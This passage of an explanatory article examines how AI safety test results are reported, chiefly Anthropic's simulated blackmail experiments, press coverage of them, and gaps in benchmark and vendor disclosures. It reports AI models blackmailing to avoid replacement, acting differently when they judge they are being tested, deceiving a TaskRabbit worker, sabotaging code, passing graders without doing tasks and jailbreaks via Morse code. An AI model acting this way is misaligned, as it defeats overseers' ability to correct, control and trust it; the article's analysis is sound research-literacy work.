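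Anthropic's summary of these tests calls such extreme acts "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in earlier models. This is compatible with the 84 percent figure, which covers runs inside one scenario, because "rare" refers to everything the testers tried. A reader who sees only one of the two statements will badly overestimate or underestimate how common these acts are.

The test supports only the conclusion that Claude Opus 4 usually attempted blackmail in a simulation where it was instructed to weigh its goals and blackmail was its only alternative to being replaced.

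### Where the 96 percent comes from

A month later Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several developers. Each model now played "Alex", an email agent at an invented firm called Summit Bridge, and the man with the affair was an executive named Kyle Johnson. The researchers separately varied whether the firm planned to replace Alex and whether Alex had an assigned goal, such as serving American interests, that clashed with the firm's new direction. They ran each model 100 times per condition.

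| What Claude Opus 4 faced | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| System card: replacement shares the model's values | 84% |
| Later study: replacement only, new system has the same goals | 86% |
| Later study: replacement and a clash of goals | 96% |
| The same, plus an order not to use personal affairs as leverage | 37% |
| Neither replacement nor a clash of goals | 0% |

The 96 percent figure comes from a harsher condition, so the appropriate comparison is between 84 and 86 percent. With 100 runs, those two figures are statistically indistinguishable.

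Other models reacted differently to the harsher condition. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 blackmailed in 80 percent of runs when it had a conflicting goal. When faced with replacement alone, it and three other models blackmailed in about zero percent of runs.

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Over 500 runs, it said the case was real 21.4 percent of the time and an evaluation 64.8 percent of the time. It blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs it called real and 6.5 percent of those it called evaluations. Those two groups include about 80 blackmail attempts, or 16 percent of all runs. Even if the model had blackmailed in every run where it gave no verdict, the total would be about 30 percent, so adding the question cut the rate by more than half. The gap between 55.1 and 6.5 percent is also a reason to worry that staged tests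 understate misbehaviour. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its action, and says it can't be sure of either reading.

Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

### What reporters kept and what they dropped

The table compares eight articles about these tests. Its middle columns show whether the text ever gave the conditions that produced the behaviour.

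| Article | Claim in the headline | Fictional setting | Prompt about goals | Only two options | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* | Resorts to blackmail | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) | Has the ability | Yes | No | No | None |
| Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* | Threatened an engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Most" |
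| Shibu (2025), in *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* | Will likely blackmail "you" | Yes | No | Yes | 84% |
| PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* | Will resort to it in 84% of runs | No | Yes | No | 84% |
| Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* | Up to 96% when under threat | Yes | Yes | Yes | 96% |
| Urbain (2025), in *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators* | Threatens its creators, in stress tests | No | No | No | None |
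| Siddell (2026), in *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil* | Threatened a user | Yes | No | No | None |

Six of the eight articles mention somewhere that the company or its emails were invented, but none of the headlines do. Urbain's headline comes closest by referring to stress-testing. The articles therefore mostly mislead people who read only the headline or the first paragraph.

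The wording of a headline changes what it claims about the test. Axios's "ability" is close to what the test established, but the BBC's "resorts to" describes a habit. Nolan's May headline and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* report an event in the past tense, although no engineer existed. Both articles are much more accurate than their headlines. Nolan calls the test "fictional and highly contrived", and The Decoder includes the condition that the replacement had similar values.

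Shibu opens the article by predicting that the model "will likely resort to blackmail" if it detects a plan to take it offline. A few paragraphs later, Shibu quotes Anthropic's phrase "rare and difficult to elicit". The two statements can't both describe the model a subscriber would use, and Shibu doesn't explain that the first applies only to the test scenario.

PC Gamer told readers that the 84 percent figure "requires context", then described the emails, the affair and the instruction about goals. It left out that the company and the engineer were fictional and that the model had no other way to survive. Someone who read the whole article could still believe that Anthropic's software had threatened one of Anthropic's own staff.

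In a report for the news agency AFP, which Fortune carried, Urbain writes that the model, threatened with being unplugged, "lashed back by blackmailing an engineer". The photo caption repeats the sentence. Urbain correctly adds, but only well below the caption, that such behaviour appears only when researchers deliberately stress-test models in extreme scenarios.

Nolan's June article merged the two experiments. It described the system card's test, with its engineer and its instruction about long-term consequences, and then gave 96 percent as the rate in "the same test". The headline applies the figure to models whose "goals or existence" are under threat, but 96 percent was the rate when both were threatened. The article also calls DeepSeek-R1's 79 percent the lowest rate, but among all 16 models, the rate was 15 percent for GPT-4o, 9 percent for Qwen3 and about zero for Llama 4 Maverick.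 To its credit, the article quotes Anthropic at length on how the models were forced to choose between failure and harm.

A year after the test, Siddell wrote for GB News that the model "turned its ire on a user" after reading too much science fiction. She described the test as a "peculiar incident". She did use the words "fictional company", but in a sentence saying that Claude's software "was installed" there, as if the company were a real customer.

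Some short versions were accurate. The headline *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives* includes the forced choice. Notebookcheck described the blackmail as a "brittle corner case" and said such acts remain rare in ordinary contexts. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) uses the word "fictional" three times in its first sentence and later states that 96 percent is not a real-world rate.

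### Was the scenario worth reporting at all?

Many critics thought the scenario too artificial to mean much. In August 2025 Benj Edwards wrote in Ars Technica, under the headline *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, that the set-up "bordered on theatrical", and compared it to teaching chess only from checkmate positions. He got one detail wrong, writing that the researchers told the model it had already tried ethical approaches and failed. Anthropic's study describes emails implying that employees had tried to change Kyle's mind.

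wendywee, in *Not a Mastermind*, quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who sees such models as "role-players". The prompt cast the model as an advanced AI under threat and hinted heavily at blackmail, so it produced what usually comes next in stories of that kind. This may well be how the behaviour arises. It is less good as reassurance, because an agent with access to a real mailbox would send the same email whether or not it was playing a part.

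Another objection is that Anthropic's researchers repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make misbehaviour more likely in two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4. The rates for those two therefore don't measure how they behave in an average situation, and they may make Claude look worse than rival models for which nobody tuned the prompts.

The Internet Governance Project takes the argument furthest, holding that AI safety researchers need to find danger just as doctoral students need a significant correlation, and that signs of autonomy vanish once the exact instructions are public. The second claim fits the blackmail study poorly, because Anthropic released the study's code and the behaviour did not vanish. No model blackmailed anyone when there was neither a threat nor a clash of goals, which shows that the circumstances triggered the behaviour. But nobody had instructed the models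 to blackmail.

That post responds to a Wall Street Journal article about an AI application that "bullied" a Denver engineer after he rejected its code. The post asks whether the whole thing was a simulation and whether the engineer was part of the experiment. A reader who has seen many staged tests presented as real events may start to doubt real events too, and be falsely reassured.

Defenders of such tests, as in *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, acknowledge that the scenarios took many iterations and barely resemble normal use. Anthropic runs them to find failures before they arise on their own. The artificiality matters little for showing that a failure can happen, since one clear case is enough, but it matters a great deal for estimating how often the failure will happen.

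Milder versions of the scenario partly support both camps. One of its harshest critics rewrote the emails to resemble a routine switch from one supplier's model to another's, and ran Claude Opus 4 ten times on each of three versions. The model resorted to blackmail in only one of the 30 runs, but it often leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical objections to the switch. It accepted the change without resistance in only about half the runs. He found this more alarming than the original result. Then he deleted an instruction telling the model to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and the model no longer resisted in ten runs of one version. In the original scenario, it still resorted to blackmail after the same deletion. These trials are small and informal, but they suggest that the instruction about goals, which Axios, Shibu, Urbain and Siddell left out, was an important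 detail.

According to a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, the test was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". The team member said this to the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus, and Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, reposted it. This is one employee's account, and it doesn't make the percentages wrong, but it does explain why the scenario has an affair, a deadline and a villain's letter. When researchers choose a scenario for its vividness, the vivid details are likely to be what spreads.

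### Anthropic's explanation and its cure

In May 2026 Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study that gives an account of the cause. The company believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. This is plausible, since the 2025 system card had already reported a related effect. An early version of Claude Opus 4 took on the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included published transcripts from Anthropic's own research.

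Anthropic addressed the blackmail with more training. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation, where earlier models blackmailed "up to 96% of the time". The Next Web described the new training data as stories in which cornered AI characters choose well and explain why. In Anthropic's somewhat different summary, the team settled on examples in which the user, not the AI, faces the ethical dilemma, because these look unlike the test.

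That choice is the best argument that the models learned something more general than how to pass one test. But if Anthropic again used 100 runs, zero cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. The scenario is also famous and its code is public, so a newer model may recognise it, and Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it stated that it was in a test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in frontier models acting as autonomous agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A newspaper that reported "blackmail problem solved" would make the 2025 mistake in reverse, by treating a result in one scenario as a general fact about behaviour.

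It is harder to establish what caused the behaviour than to show that training removes it, because removing a behaviour doesn't prove where it came from. Anthropic says it "believes" its explanation, and The Next Web similarly called the explanation plausible but said it was uncertain whether it was complete. Siddell's headline stated it as fact.

### Tests that reach real people

The most famous earlier case involved a real person. In March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described a trial by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

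Popular retellings had GPT-4 hiring a human and tricking him, apparently on its own initiative. According to the Center's fuller account, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and carried out the model's instructions in the browser, because the model could not operate the site itself. OpenAI's card also reported that early versions of GPT-4 were ineffective at replicating themselves and gathering resources without help. The test showed that GPT-4 could write a lie that one worker believed when a person chose the site and did the clicking. It was still more than a simulation, because the model deceived a real worker.

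In *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, Stan (2026) reported in October that Claude models had sent a false tip to police and filed visa forms during tests. The page's browser title ends with "during testing", but the headline above the article leaves those words out. They don't settle how serious the matter was, because if a test sends a message to a real police force, it has caused a real event, and a headline in the past tense is right.

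### A cyber range without defenders

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds them to see how far a model can get on its own. In 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated company. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent. AISI also said the ranges lack active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off an alert.

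When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same range, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* listed the missing defences among the key points at the top of the article. Digital Today, a Korean outlet summarising a report from the Japanese site CoinPost, said the range simulates "real network environments and defenses", the opposite of AISI's main caveat. Either CoinPost or Digital Today could have introduced the error.

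A headline that AI can now break into any company would be justified only if the defences missing from the test made no difference. A reader who dismissed the results because those defences were missing would also be mistaken, because a small firm with nobody monitoring its systems is not very different from the test range.

A headline can include the test condition, as the institute's own titles show. In September AISI published a post titled "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations".

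### Who adds the exaggeration

The best evidence on whether sources or reporters exaggerate comes from research on health news. In a 2014 BMJ study, Petroc Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and with 668 news stories.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it when the release did | News stories containing it when the release did not |
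|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers beyond the paper's | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| A correlation presented as a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal findings applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the university's text when reporters received it. The study is observational and can't prove that the releases caused the news stories' errors. It also found little evidence that exaggerated releases won more coverage. The animal findings are the closest parallel to a staged AI test, since both involve applying a result from a controlled stand-in to the real world. For AI, the *Frontier Lag* analysis estimates that about half of paper abstracts overgeneralise, but it doesn't follow those claims into the news. The articles about the blackmail test are too few and too unsystematically selected to estimate a rate of exaggeration.

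In this one case, the blame can be divided between the headline writers and Anthropic's staff. The system card described the fictional company, the instruction and the forced choice in three consecutive paragraphs, so the headlines of May 2025 went beyond their source. Anthropic's staff were less careful elsewhere. Aengus Lynch, then a safety researcher there, wrote on X that "we see blackmail across all frontier models", whatever goals they have, without mentioning a simulation. Both the BBC and Shibu quoted him. But in the study published a month later, four models had blackmail rates of about zero when they faced replacement without an assigned goal.

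Anthropic also contributed to Nolan's errors in June. In its post, it offers "the full story" behind the system card's finding, but then describes a different version of the experiment. The first chart shows only five models, the lowest being DeepSeek-R1 at 79 percent, and the chart with all 16 comes much further down. A reporter on deadline who stopped at the first chart would have written what Nolan wrote. Anthropic does call the setting simulated in its caption.

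Commentators offer explanations that go beyond this evidence. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, an essay for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) suggest that outlets want clicks, that some journalists don't know their wording is inaccurate, and that others repeat developers' own humanlike language. They offer no data on which of these is most common. They recommend avoiding verbs that imply intention, which would help with "lashed back". But a headline that "Claude's output contained a blackmail threat" would still leave out the more important fact that the company was invented.

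Developers also publish alarming sentences when they disclose risks to investors, which companies do partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* (IBTimes UK, October 2026) covered the company's filing for a stock market listing, which warns that future Claude models could develop manipulative or self-preserving behaviour. The warning describes a possible risk, not a test result or actual harm. Current Claude models scored zero on the evaluation by then, but a reader who saw only the headline could easily take it as confirmation of the story from May 2025.

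Within a week of the original coverage, Fortune reporter Goldman (2025) argued in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* that competitors' phrases such as "will scheme" and "resorted to blackmail" were of little use if they left people wondering whether every chatbot was plotting against them. She also worried that other developers would disclose less after seeing Anthropic criticised harshly in public for disclosing an unflattering test. OpenAI had recently released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google had published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late.

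## What summaries leave out, and what "no evidence of danger" means

A summary can mislead readers even before a journalist shortens it. Its writers may leave out what readers need to check a result, or write as if no danger exists because they looked and found none. Readers rarely notice omissions, so the evidence on them comes from researchers who have compared many documents with a list of what they should contain.

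### Gaps in the public record

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered published test results into one database. On 4 June 2026 the database held 101,955 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The paper then measured how much of this a reader could check.

| Finding | Counted over | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 96.5% lack a setting needed to rerun the test | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric | At least one required setting is missing |
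| Documentation is 10.7% complete at the median | 635 benchmarks | Average of 28 fields, each scored from 0 to 1 |
| 98.2% have a single reporter | 49,865 pairings of model and benchmark | Only one party published a score |
| 51.9% show conflicting scores | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric | Scores differ by more than 5% of the metric's range |

To count as repeatable, a result needed a record of the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, and of the limit on the length of its answers. Tests of agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, also needed a record of the software, the plan and the limits on the run. The length limit was missing from 95.6 percent of the combinations and the temperature from 93.9 percent.

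A score can be correct even if its settings are missing, but someone who gets a different score can't tell whether the original tester made a mistake or used other settings. For the 180 pairings that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders' records had an average of 16.6 percent of the basic fields filled in, and developers' records had none. An empty field doesn't prove secrecy, because a developer may have published the temperature in a PDF that nobody copied into the database. That could explain part of the gap.

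The median benchmark had 10.7 percent of its documentation fields filled, or three out of 28, but this is weak evidence that benchmark designers document only a tenth of what they should. Reuel and colleagues took much of this information from cards that another tool compiles automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for OpenAI's GPT-5, documentation was 93 percent complete for those with a card and 11 percent for the others. Two-thirds of all the benchmarks had no card, so the median almost certainly falls among them and partly measures how many benchmarks the tool had reached.

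The conflicting scores come from 94 of just 181 groups. Organisations don't choose at random which results to repeat, and the 5 percent rule ignores chance variation between runs, so this doesn't mean that half of all published scores are off by five points. Some of the gaps are still too large to dismiss. Three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7 to 98.9 percent on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. One organisation reported 20.9 percent for Meta's Llama 3.2 on a general knowledge test, and another reported 61.8 percent. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two may have tested different models under one name.

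The database over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models, and it covers only language models. It also records what people published about tests, not how well they ran them. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation. They admit they can't fully prevent this misreading, although the site has a plain-language view for policy readers. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that, for most scores, readers have only one party's report and too few settings to check it. Public buyers find similar gaps in vendors' fact sheets.

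### What companies choose to show

A launch announcement reaches many more people than a database does, and the company decides which tests go into it. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collected the benchmarks that 11 companies and research groups highlighted in announcements of 139 model releases during 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release. Even the most popular, a set of problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A reader who compares two companies' announcements will therefore often find no test in common.

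Selection can also make a model look better than it is without a single false number. Suppose a company's model is exactly as good as its rival's, and the company runs both on 20 independent benchmarks, with an even chance of winning each. The chance that it wins at least five is

1 − (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.994

so it can almost always publish a chart of five victories. Baack and colleagues didn't have access to the unpublished results and can't show that any company did this. They did find that developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks that they used on their own models.

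Announcements also labelled benchmarks inconsistently. They described LiveCodeBench, a programming test, as a test of coding 53.7 percent of the time and as a test of reasoning or something else the rest of the time. Benchmarks stayed popular despite known errors. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29 percent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60 percent of the announcements' mentions of that test came after this report.

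None of the 231 benchmarks measured safety or bias. Baack and colleagues left out model cards, where developers usually put such results, so the finding is about what companies advertise. A reader could mistake it for evidence that the companies didn't test for either.

Model cards have also had gaps. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) searched 32,111 cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, for the standard sections. About 74 percent had something on training, 17 percent on limitations and 15 percent on evaluation. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39 percent covered limitations and 47 percent covered evaluation. The figures show which sections developers skipped when nobody required them, but they don't describe today's system cards, because the data date from October 2022 and many of the cards accompanied small projects.

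The same researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of these models rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. Downloads measure reliance, and the study didn't test whether anyone understood the cards. A fuller card could therefore bring a developer more users whether or not those users read its warnings.

### What a clean test can rule out

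Suppose Pip, the invented school chatbot, had refused all 100 harmful requests instead of 97. Its developer would be tempted to write that Pip doesn't answer harmful requests. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 trials is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The largest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 percent of the time satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

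or about 3 percent. At that rate, Pip would answer 59 of 2,000 harmful requests a year. This is almost the same as the estimate from the test with three failures, so a perfect score on 100 requests doesn't exclude the failure rate that the imperfect score suggested.

If a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact counts: 29 trials without a failure put the rate below 10 percent with 95 percent confidence, 299 put it below 1 percent, and 2,995 put it below 0.1 percent. Lowering the limit tenfold takes about ten times as many trials.

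The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and match the conditions in which people will use the system. If Pip's developers wrote ten requests and reworded each one ten times, they would have much less evidence than 100 separate requests would provide. No number of trials covers a kind of request that the testers never tried. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes an AI system that gave bomb-making instructions whenever somebody asked in Morse code, a flaw that people found only after the system's release.

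Attackers also search for the requests that testers missed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 commercial systems, and concludes that most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that testers are probably better than amateur attackers but may not match a government's specialists. When testers find nothing dangerous, that can therefore be good evidence that an amateur would also fail, but poor evidence that an intelligence agency would.

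It would be a mistake to conclude that clean tests are worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how far one should shift a reader's beliefs. Take a system that produces harmful answers 1 percent of the time and another that does so half as often. The chance of a clean result on 520 prompts is lower for the worse system by a factor of

(0.99 / 0.995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.07

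so a clean result cuts the odds that the reader is dealing with the worse system to about a fourteenth of what they were. Even one failure in 520 would be reassuring here, since the worse system would be expected to produce about five. A journalist who treated that one failure as proof of danger would be raising a false alarm.

The same test is almost useless for rare harms. If the rates are one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, a clean result on 520 prompts changes the odds by about 0.3 percent. Kaur checked eight existing sets of tests against this standard and found them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare catastrophic ones.

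A skilled attack can provide far more evidence than a long list of prompts. In Kaur's invented example, a team of testers breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of safe ones. If the team fails to break a new system, the odds that it is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were, which is about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts provide about a one-in-a-thousand harm. But if the team also breaks 90 percent of safe systems, its failure isn't evidence either way. A summary that reports only that "experts found no serious problems" leaves out how often those experts break other systems, which is the figure a reader needs most.

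### Two results from GPT-4o's system card

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports zero successes in 100 trials of tasks that GPT-4o would need to carry out to copy itself or gather resources, such as setting up a language model on a rented server. The model had tools and completed some of the steps, but it never finished a task. By the formula above, its true success rate on such attempts could still be about 3 percent. The rate could be higher on new kinds of tasks, because the 100 trials covered only a few tasks. On a separate set of machine learning tasks, the model succeeded in none of 10 trials, so its true rate there could be as high as 26 percent.

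OpenAI's wording fits this evidence reasonably well. Its staff concluded that GPT-4o could not "robustly take autonomous actions", which is a weaker claim than saying it could never take them. They also checked runs by hand and found that a few had passed the automatic grader without doing the task. A reader could wrongly take the zero as a permanent fact about the model. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) explains that OpenAI's own risk policy treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on ability, because somebody may later build better tools around the same model.

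The card's section on persuasion shows how much a short risk label can leave out. OpenAI measured how far articles and chatbots from GPT-4o changed people's political opinions, compared with articles by professional writers. The AI versions were not more persuasive overall but did better in 3 of 12 comparisons, which put text "marginally" into the medium-risk band under thresholds OpenAI had set in advance. Voice stayed in the low band. In a study with over 3,800 participants, AI audio clips had 78 percent of the effect of human clips, and AI conversations had 65 percent of the effect of human conversations. Little of either AI effect remained a week later.

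OpenAI then rated the whole model as medium risk, although GPT-4o was low in the other three categories, because its policy gave a model the highest rating it received in any category. A parent who saw "medium risk" might wrongly imagine a moderate danger in every category, including biological weapons, when the label came from a borderline result for written political persuasion. A reader reassured by the label might not realise that medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI's policy allowed release.

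The label doesn't overstate the evidence, and the card explains where it came from. Samadi worries that the category is more likely to be repeated than the qualification next to it. This is plausible, but Samadi's study is a close reading of documents, so it doesn't test this on readers.

### Whether dangerous-capability reports support their conclusions

The most consequential claims in system cards are that a model can't help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Stein-Perlman checked the reasoning in reports from three companies. The table gives his findings on biological weapons.

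| Model | Company's conclusion | Published evidence | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | On the verge of meaningfully helping novices, but below the high-risk threshold | Four tests; o3 was near the top of the scale on one and matched or beat experts on the others | Why these results place it below the threshold |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Doesn't consistently or completely help with the key stages | Scores on six multiple-choice tests | A comparison with people, and the score that would cause concern |
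| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | Below the level that requires stricter protection | Results on various tests, with Sonnet 4 weaker than Opus 4 | Which tests decided the matter, and what their thresholds mean |

The o3 report comes closest to overstated assurance, because its results pointed towards the ability that OpenAI judged the model not to have fully reached. But a missing explanation is not evidence of danger. Readers of all three reports can conclude only that the published results didn't settle the question, and inferring that o3 could produce a bioweapon would also go too far.

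Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies failed to draw out their models' full abilities. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind raised one of its results from about 0.15 to about 0.72 just by recalculating it to give the model several attempts. A low score can therefore reflect the rules of the test as much as the model's ability, and readers who see only a one-line conclusion can't tell which.

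His review is one critic's analysis of documents, and he calls his own examples of weak testing cherry-picked. The examples show that such problems occur but not how common they are. A commenter defended Anthropic's demanding thresholds by arguing that current tests are a poor measure of real usefulness, so even a strong score may not mean much. None of the three companies appears to have published a reply.

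*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on that family of models, states that Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't reach any of the company's Critical Capability Levels, its thresholds for severe risk. People could easily quote that sentence without the next paragraph, which adds that the model "showed some ability in all four areas" and that its best attempts at two machine learning tasks beat the best expert solutions. Google was also preparing a response to a marked rise in the model's usefulness for cyberattacks. Being below the thresholds doesn't mean that a model isn't dangerous, but a short news story is likely to leave out the paragraph about its abilities.

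Later in 2025 the companies changed their claim. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI now said their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, and based their case for safety on blocking harmful answers and preventing theft of the models. This doesn't prove the earlier claims wrong, since they concerned earlier models. But evidence that a model lacks knowledge of biology is no longer relevant. The case now depends on how well the filters withstand determined attackers, so the problem of clean results applies here too.

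Some biological tests may exaggerate danger. Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026), an unsigned article, summarises Epoch AI's review of eight companies. It reports that no current test measured whether a model could guide a person through physical laboratory work, so a perfect score on written questions could overstate the risk from a novice. The article also describes an omission that could hide danger. Anthropic set a threshold of a fivefold improvement in a person's performance without giving the baseline, so the threshold could mean going from 0.1 to 0.5 percent or from 20 to 100 percent.

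### What developers can reasonably leave out

Developers have good reasons for publishing less than they know. No system card can reproduce the whole internal record, as Samadi acknowledges. Some details are hazardous, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that methods for drawing out a system's more dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share. Test questions also stay useful for longer if they are kept secret, because developers can't train models on them, whether by accident or on purpose.

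These reasons cover attack prompts, laboratory questions and techniques for getting round safeguards, but not most of the omissions described above. Publishing the number of trials, the temperature, the baseline behind "fivefold" or the score that would have changed the developer's conclusion would not help a weapons-maker. Samadi considers shortening acceptable if a reader can still follow the steps from the task to the result, the threshold, the safeguards and the remaining risk. Similarly, *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) treats the absence of a worrying ability as a claim that holds only "under a stated evaluation regime".

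Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. According to Samadi, the company admits in its current policy that it can't specify in advance exactly which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The policy instead requires a written argument covering the threats considered, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk. If the company publishes enough of that argument, readers can dispute it more easily than a bare statement that a model fell below a threshold.

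When the details are hazardous, a developer can show them to an outsider who reports whether the conclusion holds. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts model access and computing credits from companies. The public still can't see the evidence, but it no longer has to rely on the developer alone.

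## Vendor self-reports in public procurement

A city that buys an AI system rarely has an outside evaluator to check the vendor's tests. It sends vendors a list of questions, and its own staff judge the answers. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) describes how one city scores bids for IT contracts, based on an interview with a procurement specialist there. Ten city employees give each proposal between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. Then they meet, compare scores and choose three vendors to give a live demonstration.

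Members of a procurement panel may know a great deal about building permits but nothing about testing software that answers questions about permits. They treat whatever the vendor wrote in the "performance" box as the evaluation summary.

### The GovAI FactSheet

The best-known American form, the GovAI Coalition's AI FactSheet, grew out of vendors' reluctance to answer such questions. In 2023, staff in San José, California, asked companies how their products used data and found them hesitant to reply, according to the coalition's history page, *Government AI Coalition*. Staff in other governments had the same trouble. About 50 agencies met that November and formed the coalition, which published the FactSheet in March 2024. By April 2026 the coalition had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies (Andrews, 2026, *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model*).

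The current version of the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open questions, each with a text box. Vendors describe what the system is for, what data they trained and tested it on, what biases it has and when it performs poorly. The question on performance covers which metrics the vendor uses, how the system currently scores on them, and how a user can monitor it after deployment. Vendors also have to disclose whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or bias, and whether the agency may read the study. The questions are sensible, but the coalition sets no minimum for any answer. It checks that forms are complete but not that the answers are accurate, and it leaves each agency to interpret them.

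Vendors choose the measure, the test and the wording on a FactSheet, so two FactSheets are harder to compare than two food labels. The GovAI Coalition has described the form as the "nutrition facts" of an AI system, but the law fixes the units and categories on a food label, which lets a shopper compare two cereals.

### What 39 vendors wrote

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how vendors use this freedom. They collected 39 completed FactSheets, some public and some restricted, that vendors had submitted by October 2025. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

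Two researchers independently scored every form using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, and settled disagreements by discussion. For evaluation, a vendor gets 1 for giving no information or only vague reassurance, 2 for partial information, such as a result without a method, and 3 for stating the method, the results, who ran the tests, and when it will test again.

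Vendors did best at explaining what their tools were for, with 16 of the 39 forms scoring 3. No form scored 3 on evaluation, where 22 scored 1 and 17 scored 2. Scores for training data were little better, with 22 forms scoring 1 and ten scoring 2. Many vendors left the box for their responsible AI strategy blank, gave a broken link or wrote that the work was still in progress.

Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor mentioned a metric but gave no number. None of the vendors who did report results had used a public dataset, so buyers could not repeat the tests or use them to compare products.

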